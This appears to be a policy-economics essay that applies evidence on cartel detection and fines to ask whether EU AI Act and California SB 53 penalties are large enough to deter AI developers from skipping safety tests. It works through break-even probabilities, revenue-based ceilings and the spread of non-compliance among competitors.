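Nobody has a list of undiscovered cartels, so economists have tried to infer the chance of detection from how long the discovered ones lasted. If every cartel has the same chance h of being caught each year, and nothing else ends it, cartels last 1/h years on average, which is ten years if the chance is 10% and five if it is 20%. Under these assumptions, a sample of mostly short-lived cartels suggests that the yearly chance of detection is high.

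*Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) used this method on American cases and put the chance of an indictment at no more than 13–17% in a given year. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) applied it to the European Union and found 12.9–13.3%. The American estimate used 184 convictions and the European one 86, according to *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* (Harrington and Wei).

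These are annual figures, and most cartels run for several years. The chance that a cartel is caught within n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Chance per year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 7 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13% | 34% | 50% | 62% |
| 17% | 43% | 61% | 73% |

Both estimates come only from cartels that the authorities eventually caught. Harrington and Wei showed that if all cartels have the same chances of being caught and of collapsing, the caught ones are a fair sample, and their average lifetime matches that of all cartels. The estimates would be too high if the uncaught cartels were better at hiding and lasted longer.

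The average lifetime of discovered cartels is a biased estimate for all cartels only if cartels differ from one another. Cartels that are easy to detect end early and are overrepresented among discovered cartels, which makes the average too short. Cartels whose members soon fall out often disappear before anyone notices, which makes it too long. Using 224 American cartels formed between 1960 and 1985, Harrington and Wei estimated that the average lifetime of discovered cartels could be up to 15% shorter or 10% longer than that of all cartels, a small error compared with others in this field.

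A more serious problem is that a cartel can end without being caught. The lifetimes measure the chance that a cartel ends for any reason, which Harrington and Wei put at about 17% a year, so the published rates are only an upper limit on the chance of being caught. Many researchers missed this, including Harrington in an earlier paper.

The same data are also consistent with almost any number of cartels escaping. If discovery is no more likely after a collapse than before it, then

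share that escapes = 1 − (chance of being caught per year ÷ chance of ending per year).

The 17% chance that a cartel ends in a given period includes the chance that it is caught. If the chance of being caught in that period is 15%, then 12% of cartels are never caught. If it is 2%, then 88% are never caught. Data on how long cartels last are not enough to determine which chance of being caught is closer to the truth.

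The 50% in the table is therefore also an upper limit on the chance of being caught within five years. If only half of the endings came from discovery, that chance would be about 25%.

Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, used a method that ecologists use to study animals they cannot count. They trap some, mark them, release them, and see how many turn up in later traps. Ormosi treated companies caught in one EU cartel as the marked animals and looked at how often they were caught again between 1985 and 2005. He concluded that authorities discover fewer than one cartel in five, and he regarded this estimate as an upper limit because the method also leaves out companies that are never caught. A company might become more careful after a first conviction, or the authority might watch it more closely, and either would distort the result.

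### What convicted cartels paid

In *Does Crime Pay?* (2019), Connor and Lande compared the sanctions on 75 cartels in the United States with the sanctions that would have deterred them, a comparison they first published in *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy* (2012). For each cartel, they added up the fines on companies and executives, the settlements paid to victims, and the time executives spent in prison or under house arrest, which they valued at $6 million a year. To estimate the sanction that would have deterred the cartel, they divided its overcharge by an assumed 25–30% chance of detection and conviction.

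Connor and Lande found that actual sanctions were 9–12% of the optimal level using medians, and 16–21% using means. Sanctions might have been too high for only one cartel and were about right for one other. The remaining 73 paid too little, and half of the sample paid less than a tenth of the optimal amount. Connor and Lande concluded that sanctions should be five times as high.

Reversing the division by 25–30% shows that sanctions on convicted cartels came to roughly 36–40% of the overcharge on the median figures and 64–70% on the means. The typical cartel thus kept part of its gain even after being caught, so its break-even probability was above 1. Better detection could not have deterred it without larger penalties.

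The value Connor and Lande put on prison is debatable, but they say that even $60 million a year would not have changed their conclusions significantly, because nobody was confined in 48 of the 75 cases. They left out legal fees, managers' time and damage to the companies' reputations, which makes the sanctions look smaller than they were. They also left out interest on the overcharges and the loss to people who stopped buying, which makes the sanctions look larger relative to the harm.

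The most disputed input is the overcharge. Connor has collected overcharge estimates going back to 1700, and the 2019 article reports a median of 23% and a mean of 49%. *On the plausibility of small cartel overcharges* (Padilla, Andreu and colleagues, 2024) cites later work by Connor with a median of 25% for all periods and 21% for 2000–2019. It also cites researchers who removed doubtful estimates or corrected for bias and got medians of 16–18%. In the cleaned data, 23% of cartels overcharged by less than 10%, and 7% had no measurable effect on prices. Padilla and three co-authors work for Compass Lexecon, a consultancy whose economists testify in cartel cases. Companies defending against damages claims benefit if courts believe that small overcharges are common.

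If the true overcharges were a third smaller than Connor and Lande's estimates, American sanctions would rise from 9–21% of the optimal level to only about 14–32%. They would reach the optimal level only if the overcharges were about a fifth of the estimates or less.

Economists disagree more about Europe. Harrington and Wei cite one paper that calls "underdeterrence" in cartel cases a myth and another that calls "overenforcement" one. They also cite Katsoulacos and Ulph, who calculated in 2013 that the best fine would be about 75% of what the EU's formula produces, which would make European fines too high. But Katsoulacos and Ulph assumed that 15% of cartels are caught and punished each year. Harrington and Wei showed that this rate is an upper limit, and a lower rate would raise the recommended fine.

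### A five-year cartel

A simple case shows why the required fine is so large. Suppose that a cartel earns each member an extra 10% of its sales for five years. The gain is 50% of one year's sales. If the probability of a sanction is one third, the fine has to be

50% ÷ ⅓ = 150% of annual sales.

If the gain were 20% of sales, the fine would have to be 300%.

The EU caps cartel fines at 10% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding year. For a company that sells only the cartelised product, that cap is one fifteenth of the fine needed to deter it. The company would still make a net gain of 40% of a year's sales even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine.

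The European Commission's formula for fines can produce much more than this before the ceiling applies. *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo, 2013) explains that the Commission takes up to 30% of a company's annual sales in the affected market, multiplies that by the number of years the cartel lasted, and adds 15–25% of a year's sales as a deterrent. For a five-year cartel, the fine could reach 5 × 30% + 25%, or 175% of a year's sales, before any increase for aggravating circumstances. That would be enough to deter the cartel, but the ceiling then cuts the fine to 10% of turnover.

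In the United States, the maximum fine on a company is the greatest of $100 million, twice the cartel's gain and twice the victims' loss. The table shows each penalty separately, for a company that sells only the cartel's product and is large enough that the $100 million figure doesn't set its maximum fine.

| Penalty | Share of annual sales | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fine that only removes the gain | 50% | 1 |
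| US maximum, twice the gain | 100% | 0.5 |
| Triple damages, if victims recover everything | 150% | 0.33 |
| EU formula at its highest, before the ceiling | 175% | 0.29 |
| EU ceiling | 10% | 5 |

American cartel victims seldom recover their full losses. In 71 cases that Connor and Lande examined, the median settlement was 37% of the victims' losses before any tripling, which would be about 19% of annual sales in this example.

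The EU ceiling is less of a problem when the cartel covers a small part of a large company's business. If the company's worldwide turnover is fifteen times its sales of the cartelised product, the ceiling of 10% of turnover equals 150% of those sales, which is the fine required.

### How much harm the law prevents

Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi estimated in *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement* that competition law deters about two thirds of the harm that cartels would otherwise do. This is surprising if cartels are usually profitable, because one would then expect companies to form them whenever they could.

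*Does enforcement deter cartels?* (Bos, Davies and colleagues, 2018) compares the overcharges of illegal cartels with those of cartels from times and places where price-fixing was legal, which show what cartels look like when nobody enforces the law. The illegal cartels had fewer very low and very high overcharges. Bos, Davies and colleagues had expected this pattern if deterrence works. A cartel that can raise prices only slightly doesn't form, because the gain would not cover the expected penalty. One that could raise them a great deal raises them less than it could, because a steep increase attracts attention and tempts members to cheat on the agreement.

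Davies and colleagues combined this comparison with a detection rate of 10–33% and ran 10,000 simulations. In the median result, the law deterred 69% of the potential harm, authorities detected 7%, and 24% went undetected. Under more cautious assumptions, the law still deterred about half.

The estimate depends heavily on the cartels with the highest overcharges. Cartels with overcharges above 40% caused 85% of the harm from legal cartels. They made up about 35% of the legal cartels but only about 23% of the illegal ones in the data. Davies and colleagues attribute much of this difference to deterrence because they assume that high prices are at least as easy to detect as moderate ones. But if the most profitable cartels were the best at hiding, the data would look much the same with less deterrence. When the team dropped the assumption, the median barely changed, but the cautious estimate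 fell from about half to a quarter.

Most of the legal cartels also operated before 1945 and most of the illegal ones after. Bos and colleagues adjusted for observable differences, such as period and region, and the pattern remained. They called their result a "tentative confirmation" of deterrence. Both papers use Connor's overcharge data, so doubts about the data's quality apply to them as well as to Connor and Lande.

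The two findings can both be true, because Connor and Lande studied only cartels that had formed, which leaves out companies that expected to lose money by fixing prices. Suppose 13 possible cartels each face an expected sanction of €30 million. Twelve would gain €25 million each, and one would gain €150 million. The twelve don't form, which prevents two thirds of the potential harm if harm is proportional to gain. The last one does form, and a researcher who studied it would find an expected sanction of a fifth of its gain.

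This example covers companies that would gain little, but Davies and colleagues found that most of the prevented harm came from cartels that could have gained a lot. For those cartels, the second part of the explanation by Bos and colleagues matters more. Even a modest expected penalty makes membership less valuable, which gives each member more reason to undercut the others, so the cartel may have to set a lower price to stay together. The law can therefore prevent much of the harm even if price-fixing remains profitable.

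### Leniency programmes

Any member of a cartel can expose the others. Leniency programmes encourage this by cancelling or reducing the fine for the first member to confess. The United States strengthened its programme in 1993, and the European Commission introduced one in 1996. Padilla and colleagues report that more than half of the Commission's cartel fines since 1998 have included a reduction for leniency.

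Leniency programmes raise the probability of a sanction, because confessions give the authority evidence that it could not easily have found. They also increase what a member gains by cheating on the cartel. A company that undercuts its partners can normally still be fined for the price-fixing it took part in, but full leniency lets it undercut them and report them on the same day without being fined. Each member knows that the others can do this too, so each has a reason to be first.

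The evidence that this deters cartels is mixed. Later authors have described the result of Nathan Miller's 2009 study of American cases differently. Bos and colleagues say that discoveries rose after 1993 and then fell below their earlier level, which would be consistent with fewer cartels forming. Ormosi says that Miller found more detection but no change in deterrence. Levenstein and Suslow (2015), in *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, analysed how more than 500 American cartels formed and broke up between 1961 and 2013, and found no significant effect from the stronger policy. They also found that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, presumably because future profits were worth less to the members. This suggests that companies in cartels weigh costs and benefits, as Becker assumed.

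Leniency also has a drawback, because the company that confesses may pay no fine. In the United States, though, its victims can still sue it for damages.

### Fines based on revenue

Regulators usually calculate cartel fines from revenue because it is easier to measure than illegal profit. Bageri and colleagues identified three distortions that result.

First, a ceiling based on a company's total turnover allows larger fines on companies with many lines of business. Two members of the same cartel may gain the same amount but face very different maximum fines because one also sells products outside the cartel.

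Secondly, a fine based on sales in the affected market can make a cartel raise its price even further. If the cartel expects to lose a share of its revenue, it no longer pays to make sales that would have earned only a small profit. It therefore sells less at a higher price. In the model by Bageri and colleagues, the cartel behaves as if its cost per unit had risen from c to

c ÷ (1 − βφ),

where β is the probability of a fine and φ is the fine as a share of revenue. They took a market in which each unit costs 30 to produce and a monopolist would charge 65. If the cartel has a 40% chance of losing 30% of its revenue, it acts as though each unit cost about 34 and charges about 67. Customers' benefit from the product is then 11% lower than under an ordinary monopoly.

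Third, companies with equal revenue can have different profits. Among companies convicted in EU cartel cases, Nippon Electric Glass's revenue was about 6 times its profit, while Panasonic's was 117 times. Bageri and colleagues concluded that fines based on revenue could differ by a factor of 20 for the same illegal gain. However, they used the companies' overall profits, and a company that earns little overall may still have earned a lot from its cartel.

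*Cartel Penalties Under Endogenous Detection* defends revenue-based fines against the second criticism. In this later model, higher prices make customers more suspicious, so the cartel has a reason to keep its price down. A small price increase earns little profit but still risks a large revenue-based fine, so a cautious cartel may not be worth forming. Customers can then be better off than under fines based on the overcharge.

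The AI Act's ceilings have the first distortion. At 3% of turnover, the ceiling would be €10.7 billion for Google's parent group, which had turnover of about €357 billion in the year before its GDPR fine, and €1.2 billion for a developer with €40 billion in sales. If each gained €380 million by skipping a test and would pay the maximum fine, the break-even probability would be 0.04 for Google and 0.32 for the smaller company. In practice the difference would probably be smaller, since European regulators enforcing the GDPR have fined large diversified companies only a small fraction of the maximum. The third distortion also applies, because a developer that loses money faces the same ceiling as a profitable one with the same sales.

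### How a skipped safety test differs from a cartel

A cartel that earns an extra 10% of sales each year for five years gains half a year's sales in total. The middle estimate of the gain from skipping a safety test was about 1% of the developer's annual sales, and the high estimate was 14%. A penalty ceiling set as a percentage of sales may therefore be high enough to deter many AI violations even if it is far too low to deter a cartel.

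Detection rates are harder to transfer from cartels to AI developers. A cartel has to keep meeting or communicating, so each further year gives the authorities another chance to discover it. A developer may skip a test once, over a few weeks, and leave no evidence except old records and the memories of its staff. We can't infer from a cartel detection rate of 13% a year how likely anyone is to find those records. On the other hand, the AI Office already knows which companies build the most capable models and can ask each of them for its test results, while a competition authority has to search the whole economy for unknown conspiracies.

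A single developer also has no partners who could report it, so a leniency programme could reward only its employees, but most leniency rules were written for companies. A cartel's customers pay higher prices and may notice, and in the United States they can sue for triple damages. If a developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, its customers have no loss to sue over.

Violations of AI safety rules are probably also harder to prove than price-fixing. Connor and Lande estimate that a detected cartel has a more than 90% chance of being convicted. Courts have dealt with price-fixing for more than a century, and an agreement to fix prices is illegal whatever its effect on prices. No court has yet decided what counts as adequate testing of a frontier model.

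Finally, Landes's rule requires an estimate of harm. For a cartel, the harm is close to the overcharge, which economists can measure to within a factor of two or so. For a skipped safety test, it depends on the chance of an accident that may never have happened before. Suppose skipping the test adds a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing €100 billion. The expected harm is €100 million, and if the chance of a sanction is one third, Landes's fine is €300 million. A developer that gained €380 million would skip the test and pay the fine if caught, and under Landes's rule this would be an efficient violation. If the added chance of disaster is 1%, the fine is €3 billion and the developer runs the test. A legislature that wants every developer to run the test can avoid estimating the chance of disaster by basing the fine on the gain. With the same one-third chance of a sanction, the fine must then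 be at least three times the gain, or €1.14 billion for this developer.

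## Do current AI penalties exceed the gain from noncompliance?

Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer with €40 billion in turnover is €1.2 billion. If one violation in three ends in a fine, the fine must be at least €1.14 billion to deter the developer from skipping the test, so the maximum is just enough, provided that the Commission imposes it in full and collects it immediately. This result depends heavily on the type of company, and fines of the size that European regulators usually impose would fall well short. California's $1 million penalty is less than a thousandth of what is needed.

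### Three developers at the legal maximum

Two hypothetical developers are each taking in €40 billion a year from AI. One is a diversified technology group with worldwide turnover of €357 billion, the same as Google's parent. The other sells only AI and had turnover of €5 billion last year. For both, the gain from noncompliance (G) is €5 million for skipped paperwork, €380 million for skipping a test that would have delayed a launch by 30 days, and €5.59 billion for skipping a test that would have delayed it by 90 days and given a rival a lasting lead.

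The third developer is a small firm with turnover of €100 million that trains its own general-purpose model. It could not afford the 50-person compliance team assumed for the larger companies, so it needs its own estimates, which are rougher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which looks at how companies might get around the AI Act, cites upper estimates for the cost of compliance of €400,000, or 17% of development costs. The low value of G for the small firm is that €400,000. The middle value is €5.8 million, made up of €5 million of testing and a 30-day delay that costs a tenth of the sales in that time. The high value is €23.5 million, made up of €10 million of direct costs, which is about 17% of a €60 million development budget, and the same proportional losses of sales as for the larger companies.

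The break-even probability is G divided by F. For the middle value of G and the EU's maximum fines, the calculations are:

- diversified group: €380m ÷ €10,710m = 0.035
- AI-only company, if the Commission uses last year's turnover: €380m ÷ €150m = 2.5
- AI-only company, if the Commission uses a later year's €40 billion: €380m ÷ €1,200m = 0.32
- small firm: €5.8m ÷ €15m = 0.39

| Developer | Maximum fine | Low G | Middle G | High G |
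| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU: diversified group | €10.7bn | 0.0005 | 0.035 | 0.52 |
| EU: AI-only company, turnover of €5bn | €150m | 0.033 | 2.5 | 37 |
| EU: AI-only company, turnover of €40bn | €1.2bn | 0.004 | 0.32 | 4.7 |
| EU: small firm | €15m | 0.027 | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| SB 53: diversified group or AI-only company | $1m | 5 | 380 | 5,590 |
| SB 53: small firm | None | – | – | – |

The table treats one dollar as equal to one euro, which slightly overstates SB 53's fine. Where the figure is above 1, the fine cannot deter even a developer that is certain to be caught.

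SB 53 does not adequately deter even paperwork violations, because its penalties can deter only those worth less than $1 million to the developer. If a developer fails to file an incident report that would have taken two employees two weeks, it saves about €40,000 in staff time, and the break-even probability is 0.04. But a company hiding an incident usually also wants to avoid publicity, and avoiding it is probably worth far more than $1 million to a company with €40 billion in sales.

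The small firm faces no fine in California because SB 53's civil penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) still requires smaller companies that train a frontier model to publish a report on it, and bars them from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

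Amendments cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. These changes reduced F and probably p. With the original $10 million penalty, the break-even probability would have been 0.5 for the skipped paperwork but still 38 for the skipped test.

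Even the penalties in SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would have been too small to deter the skipped test, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes them as "steep". If the computing cost $500 million and the penalty were 10% of that, the break-even probability would be 7.6, which means that even a certain penalty would be less than the gain. With a one-in-three chance of a penalty, the computing would have to cost $11.4 billion for the penalty to deter the violation.

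### The effect of using last year's turnover

The diversified group has by far the lowest break-even probabilities in the table because the ceiling is based on all its sales, including those unrelated to AI. Its maximum fine is 27% of its AI sales, compared with 3% for an AI-only company with steady turnover. If the group's AI sales were only €5 billion, the maximum fine would be more than twice that amount. The group might then decide not to offer the model in Europe at all, rather than risk being fined for an honest mistake.

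The fine would probably be far smaller than the maximum. If it were 2.8% of the maximum, as in Google's GDPR case, it would be about €300 million, which is less than the group would gain by skipping the test.

Article 101, as published by the European Commission, also leaves some doubt about whose turnover counts, because it refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention a parent company. EU competition law generally treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking, and the Commission would probably do the same here. But if the courts disagreed, a group could cap its fine at €15 million by putting its models in a subsidiary with little revenue. The break-even probability for the skipped test would then be 25.

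A ceiling based on last year's turnover can be far too low for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). It then took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) and $17 billion in the third quarter alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If the Commission fined Anthropic in December 2026, the maximum would be 3% of the 2025 figure, or about $138 million, which is 18 hours of sales at the third-quarter rate. A 30-day delay could cost Anthropic around $670 million in sales, so the break-even probability would be 4.9, meaning that even a certain fine would be smaller than the lost sales.

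If the Commission waited until January 2027, it could use 2026 turnover instead. If fourth-quarter sales stayed at October's pace, the year's total would be about $53 billion and the maximum fine would be $1.6 billion, which would lower the break-even probability to 0.42.

The Commission is very unlikely to open and finish a case in the same year as the violation, so the larger figure is the better estimate of the maximum fine a growing developer would face. But if the courts based the maximum on the year before the violation instead of the year before the decision, the smaller figure would apply however long the case lasted.

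Current revenue may also understate the gain from avoiding a delay. Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8–2.0 trillion for Anthropic's stock market listing, which mostly reflects profits that investors expect in later years. If a delayed launch reduced that valuation by 0.1%, shareholders would lose $1.8–2.0 billion, more than the maximum fine based on 2026 turnover. This loss partly overlaps with the lost sales, so adding the two would double-count some of the gain. But skipping tests could also lower the valuation if regulators caught the company.

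SB 53 has a similar problem because it uses the preceding year's revenue to decide which companies it covers. Almazora reported that Anthropic's revenue rose roughly twelvefold in 2025, so its 2024 revenue must have been about $380 million. If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, Anthropic would probably have been below the $500 million threshold for the whole year and would have faced no civil penalty.

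### Fines of the usual size, paid late

The maximum fine is the most favourable assumption for deterrence. Among the largest GDPR fines on six big companies, the median was about 7.4% of the ceiling and the highest, Meta's, was 27%. Suppose that the Commission imposes the same shares under Article 101, that the developer pays five years after the violation, and that its discount rate is 10%. Each euro of the fine is then worth 62 cents on the day of the violation. For the AI-only company with turnover of €40 billion, a typical fine has a value of

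€1,200m × 0.074 × 0.62 = €55m,

and a severe one, at Meta's share, has a value of €201 million.

| Developer and fine | Value of fine at violation | Low G | Middle G | High G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diversified group, typical | €490m | 0.01 | 0.77 | 11 |
| Diversified group, severe | €1,800m | 0.003 | 0.21 | 3.1 |
| AI-only company, typical | €55m | 0.09 | 6.9 | 101 |
| AI-only company, severe | €201m | 0.025 | 1.9 | 28 |
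| Small firm, typical | €0.7m | 0.58 | 8.4 | 34 |
| Small firm, severe | €2.5m | 0.16 | 2.3 | 9.3 |

The figures for the diversified group are probably too low. If it were fined 2.8% of the ceiling, as Google was, its break-even probability for the skipped test would be about 2, meaning that even a certain fine would be smaller than the gain. The figures for the small firm may be too high. Italy fined Clearview AI the full €20 million available, so a small company can't count on being fined only a small share of the ceiling.

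If the AI-only company's turnover doubled before the decision, its break-even probabilities would halve. A severe fine could then deter the company from skipping the test, but only if the chance of a sanction was above 94%.

In cartel enforcement, the best-studied comparison, actual sanction probabilities are much lower than that. The next table shows the largest gain each fine would deter for the AI-only company with turnover of €40 billion.

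| Sanction probability | Maximum fine, paid at once | Severe fine, paid late | Typical fine, paid late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (a pessimistic guess) | €60m | €10m | €3m |
| 13% (low estimate of the upper limit for cartels in one year) | €156m | €26m | €7m |
| 20% (Ormosi's upper limit for cartels) | €240m | €40m | €11m |
| 30% (top of Connor and Lande's assumed range) | €360m | €60m | €17m |
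| 50% (upper limit for cartels over five years, at 13% a year) | €600m | €101m | €28m |
| 100% | €1,200m | €201m | €55m |

The company gains €380 million by skipping the test. Only the maximum fine, paid at once, deters it from doing so, and only if the probability of being sanctioned is above 32%.

Two conclusions hold across the whole range of probabilities. SB 53's $1 million penalty cannot deter a large developer from skipping the test, even if the estimate of G is a hundred times too high. No fine under Article 101 can deter the AI-only company from a violation that gains it more than €1.2 billion. Such violations may not exist, though, because the high estimate of G assumes a lead that lasts a year.

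European fines should deter both large companies from skipping €5 million of paperwork. Even in the worst case in the tables, where the AI-only company pays a typical fine late, a 9% chance of being sanctioned is enough to deter it, and missing documents are easy to notice.

Whether a fine would deter a developer from skipping the test depends on a guess about lost sales. If customers wait for the new model, the developer gains only the €50 million it saves on testing. A severe fine paid late would then deter it if the chance of a sanction were at least 25%, and the maximum fine would do so at 4%. But if the delay cost the company more than 4.6% of the €3.3 billion it sells in 30 days, the gain would exceed €201 million, and a severe fine paid late would not deter it even if the fine were certain. Estimates from recent sales ranged from no loss for OpenAI to about 12% for Anthropic, so the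 same fine might deter only one of them, or deter a company only in a quiet quarter.

These comparisons count only the fine. If the chance of a sanction is one in three, a developer would have to lose €1.14 billion in total when sanctioned for the risk to deter it from skipping the test. A typical late fine accounts for €55 million of this, so lost customers, legal costs and orders from the regulator would have to make up the rest, about 2.7% of a year's sales. A developer that sells mainly to banks and hospitals could plausibly lose that much if buyers stopped trusting its safety reports. There are no data yet on how customers would react to a fine under the AI Act.

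### Violations that pay every year

A developer that skips a test before a launch gains from it once, but other violations save money for as long as they last. For example, if monitoring a model for serious incidents would cost €100 million a year, a developer saves that amount every year it fails to do the required monitoring.

Let g be the gain per year, h the chance of a sanction in any given year, and n the number of years the developer plans to continue. Assume that a sanction ends the violation. As with a cartel, the chance of a sanction within n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ, and the violation lasts [1 − (1 − h)ⁿ] ÷ h years on average. Leaving out discounting within those years, the developer obeys if

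F × [1 − (1 − h)ⁿ] > g × [1 − (1 − h)ⁿ] ÷ h.

The expression in brackets cancels, which leaves

hF > g.

The length of the violation doesn't matter, because each extra year brings both more gain and another chance of being caught. The developer only has to compare one year's gain with one year's expected fine.

For the AI-only company, a fine at the €1.2 billion ceiling has a yearly break-even probability of 100/1,200, or 8.3%. This is below the 13% upper limit for cartels, so the fine might deter the violation. With a severe late fine, the break-even probability rises to 50%, and a typical late fine cannot deter the violation. A continuing violation, like a cartel, produces new evidence for investigators each year, so the same ceiling is likely to deter it better than a one-off violation with the same total gain.

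Daily penalties may be enough to end a violation once the regulator has found it. Under the amended Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, the AI Office can use them to force the maker of an AI system to submit to an inspection, answer questions or carry out a corrective order. It apparently can't use them this way against the maker of a general-purpose model.

For the AI-only company with turnover of €40 billion, the maximum penalty of €5.5 million a day is about 20 times what it saves by not monitoring. But if the office ordered it to withdraw a feature that brought in a tenth of its sales, obeying would cost €11 million a day in revenue, so the company would lose less by refusing and paying the penalty. If the penalty were based on last year's turnover of €5 billion, the maximum would be about €0.7 million a day, or 0.6% of current daily sales, and the company might defy even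 fairly mild orders.

### India's threshold of 0.029

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, published a similar calculation for India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act and reached a much more optimistic answer. In their model, a company complies if

k < ρ(F + L),

where k is the yearly cost of complying, F the fine, L the damage to the company's reputation, and ρ the chance that a data breach occurs and leads to a sanction. They set k at 10 crore rupees (a crore is ten million), F at the law's maximum of 250 crore for inadequate safeguards, and L at 100 crore. The break-even probability is

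10 ÷ (250 + 100) = 0.029.

The paper assumes that ρ is 0.15, which makes the expected penalty ₹52.5 crore, about five times the cost of complying. It concludes that India's penalties are large relative to compliance costs and that enforcement will depend on how well the regulator detects violations.

All of these figures are illustrative, as the book acknowledges, and the only gain from breaking the law is the cost saved. If the company also wins business from competitors by breaking it, the condition becomes

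k + b < ρ(F + L),

where b is the competitive gain.

In the middle estimate for a skipped AI safety test, the total gain was 7.6 times the direct cost. At the same ratio, the Indian company would gain 76 crore, and the break-even probability would be 76/350, or 0.22. Because this exceeds the assumed ρ of 0.15, the company would break the law. In the high estimate, the gain was 28 times the direct cost, which would raise the break-even probability to 0.8. The company switches from complying to breaking the law once b exceeds 42.5 crore, a little over four times the cost of complying.

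| Competitive gain (b) | Total gain | Break-even probability | Complies if ρ is 0.15? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 crore | 0.029 | Yes |
| Middle ratio | 76 crore | 0.22 | No |
| High ratio | 280 crore | 0.80 | No |

These ratios may be too high for data protection. Better security rarely delays a product by a month, so many Indian companies would gain little from skipping it beyond the cost saved, and the original result might hold for them. That result is less convincing for a company training an AI model on personal data, because using the data unlawfully might improve the product.

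The 15% probability may also be too high. It combines the chance of a breach with the chance of a sanction after one. If 10% of companies with poor safeguards suffer a breach each year and the regulator punishes 30% of those, ρ is only 0.03, barely above the threshold calculated without any competitive gain. Excluding the reputational loss raises the break-even probability for the middle ratio from 0.22 to 0.30.

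The same book also uses invented numbers to estimate what regular inspection could achieve. If an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in a checked control 80% of the time, the chance of catching any particular fault is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. Over three yearly audits, it rises to 69%. With these numbers, a modest audit could raise detection well above the estimates for cartels, which nobody audits. The regulator would still have to prove the violation and impose the fine.

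### Other published estimates

Some published work takes a more favourable view of penalties. Christoph calls the fines in Article 101 "substantial penalties by any measure" and notes that Alphabet's could exceed €9 billion, but he does not compare that figure with what Alphabet would gain by not complying. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that the Act's penalties are heavy enough to make companies comply with the letter of the law while they look for ways around its costs. If so, the fines influence companies but do not necessarily lead them to run better tests.

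*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) offers the most direct theoretical support. It models a company that trains its own AI on a competitor's outputs, a practice known as distillation. The paper finds that a penalty need not be enormous to stop this completely, provided that detection is reliable and the chance of being caught rises with the amount of text copied. The second condition makes sense for distillation, because copying millions of answers leaves a large trail in the competitor's records. But a developer that skips a whole safety test may leave less evidence than one that runs it badly, since there are no results to examine. The paper also finds that such penalties leave users worse off, even when they deter copying.

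*Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), written when the GDPR was still a proposal, reaches the opposite conclusion about small fines. It multiplies a €1 million fine by a 1% chance of a sanction to get an expected loss of €10,000, and argues that a €1 million fine will not dissuade a company with billions in profit. That fine is about the size of SB 53's maximum. But the expected loss should be compared with the gain from the violation, not with the company's total profit. An expected loss of €10,000 is enough to deter even a very rich company from a violation worth €5,000, as long as its managers do the calculation. Total profit matters more for whether a company can survive a fine. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its listing, so it could pay any fine the AI Act allows.

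*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates a break-even probability for countries rather than companies. It considers a country that agrees to restrain its AI development but could secretly push ahead. If inspectors make m findings a month on average and the country needs w months to secure its lead, the chance of catching it in time is

1 − e^(−mw).

With a 12-month window and the payoffs in the paper's model, inspectors have to catch the country about 32% of the time, which takes one finding every 31 months. If the country needed one month, they would need a finding about every two and a half months. A short head start is therefore much harder to police, and a developer that skips a 30-day test seeks a very short one. The Commission can still fine the developer after the 30 days, but too late to prevent the early launch.

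A 32% chance of detection also offers little protection if a country cheats anyway, because 68% of such attempts would succeed. Inspectors would have to work about six times as fast to cut that share to 10%. A legislature that fears a catastrophe from a single untested model may likewise want far more detection than deterrence alone requires.

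## What happens among competing developers when the threshold is met or missed?

Comparing the expected fine (pF) with the gain from a violation (G) describes one developer deciding alone, but developers watch one another. If one skips a test, launches a month early and pays no fine, managers at its rivals will ask why they are still testing. Investors and customers may also move to the more profitable company. Profitable violations therefore tend to spread, and a fine slightly too small to deter one developer can change how the whole industry behaves.

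### How a profitable violation spreads

Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how a successful type becomes more common in a population. Economists use it for companies that copy whatever earns their competitors the most. Let x be the share of developers that comply. Complying has an average advantage of pF − G over violating, so x changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(pF − G).

Compliance spreads if the expected sanction exceeds the gain from breaking the rules and declines if it doesn't, and a bigger difference makes the change faster. The factor x(1 − x) appears because developers copy rivals who are doing better. Change is fastest when half of developers comply and slow when almost all behave the same way, because few of them then see a rival doing better by behaving differently.

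The alignment tax makes careful developers a little less successful in every period, which is the kind of steady disadvantage biologists call a selection coefficient. Without penalties, even a small tax would eventually drive compliance out of the market. Research that halved G would double the time this took but wouldn't reverse it, unless G fell below the expected sanction.

The equation doesn't specify how quickly developers copy one another. The table uses the running example, with F of €600 million and G of €300 million, and assumes that a disadvantage of €150 million cuts the ratio of compliant to violating developers by 39% a year.

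| Sanction probability | Advantage of complying | Compliance after 10 years, starting from 90% | Starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −€300m | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.25 | −€150m | 6% | under 1% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
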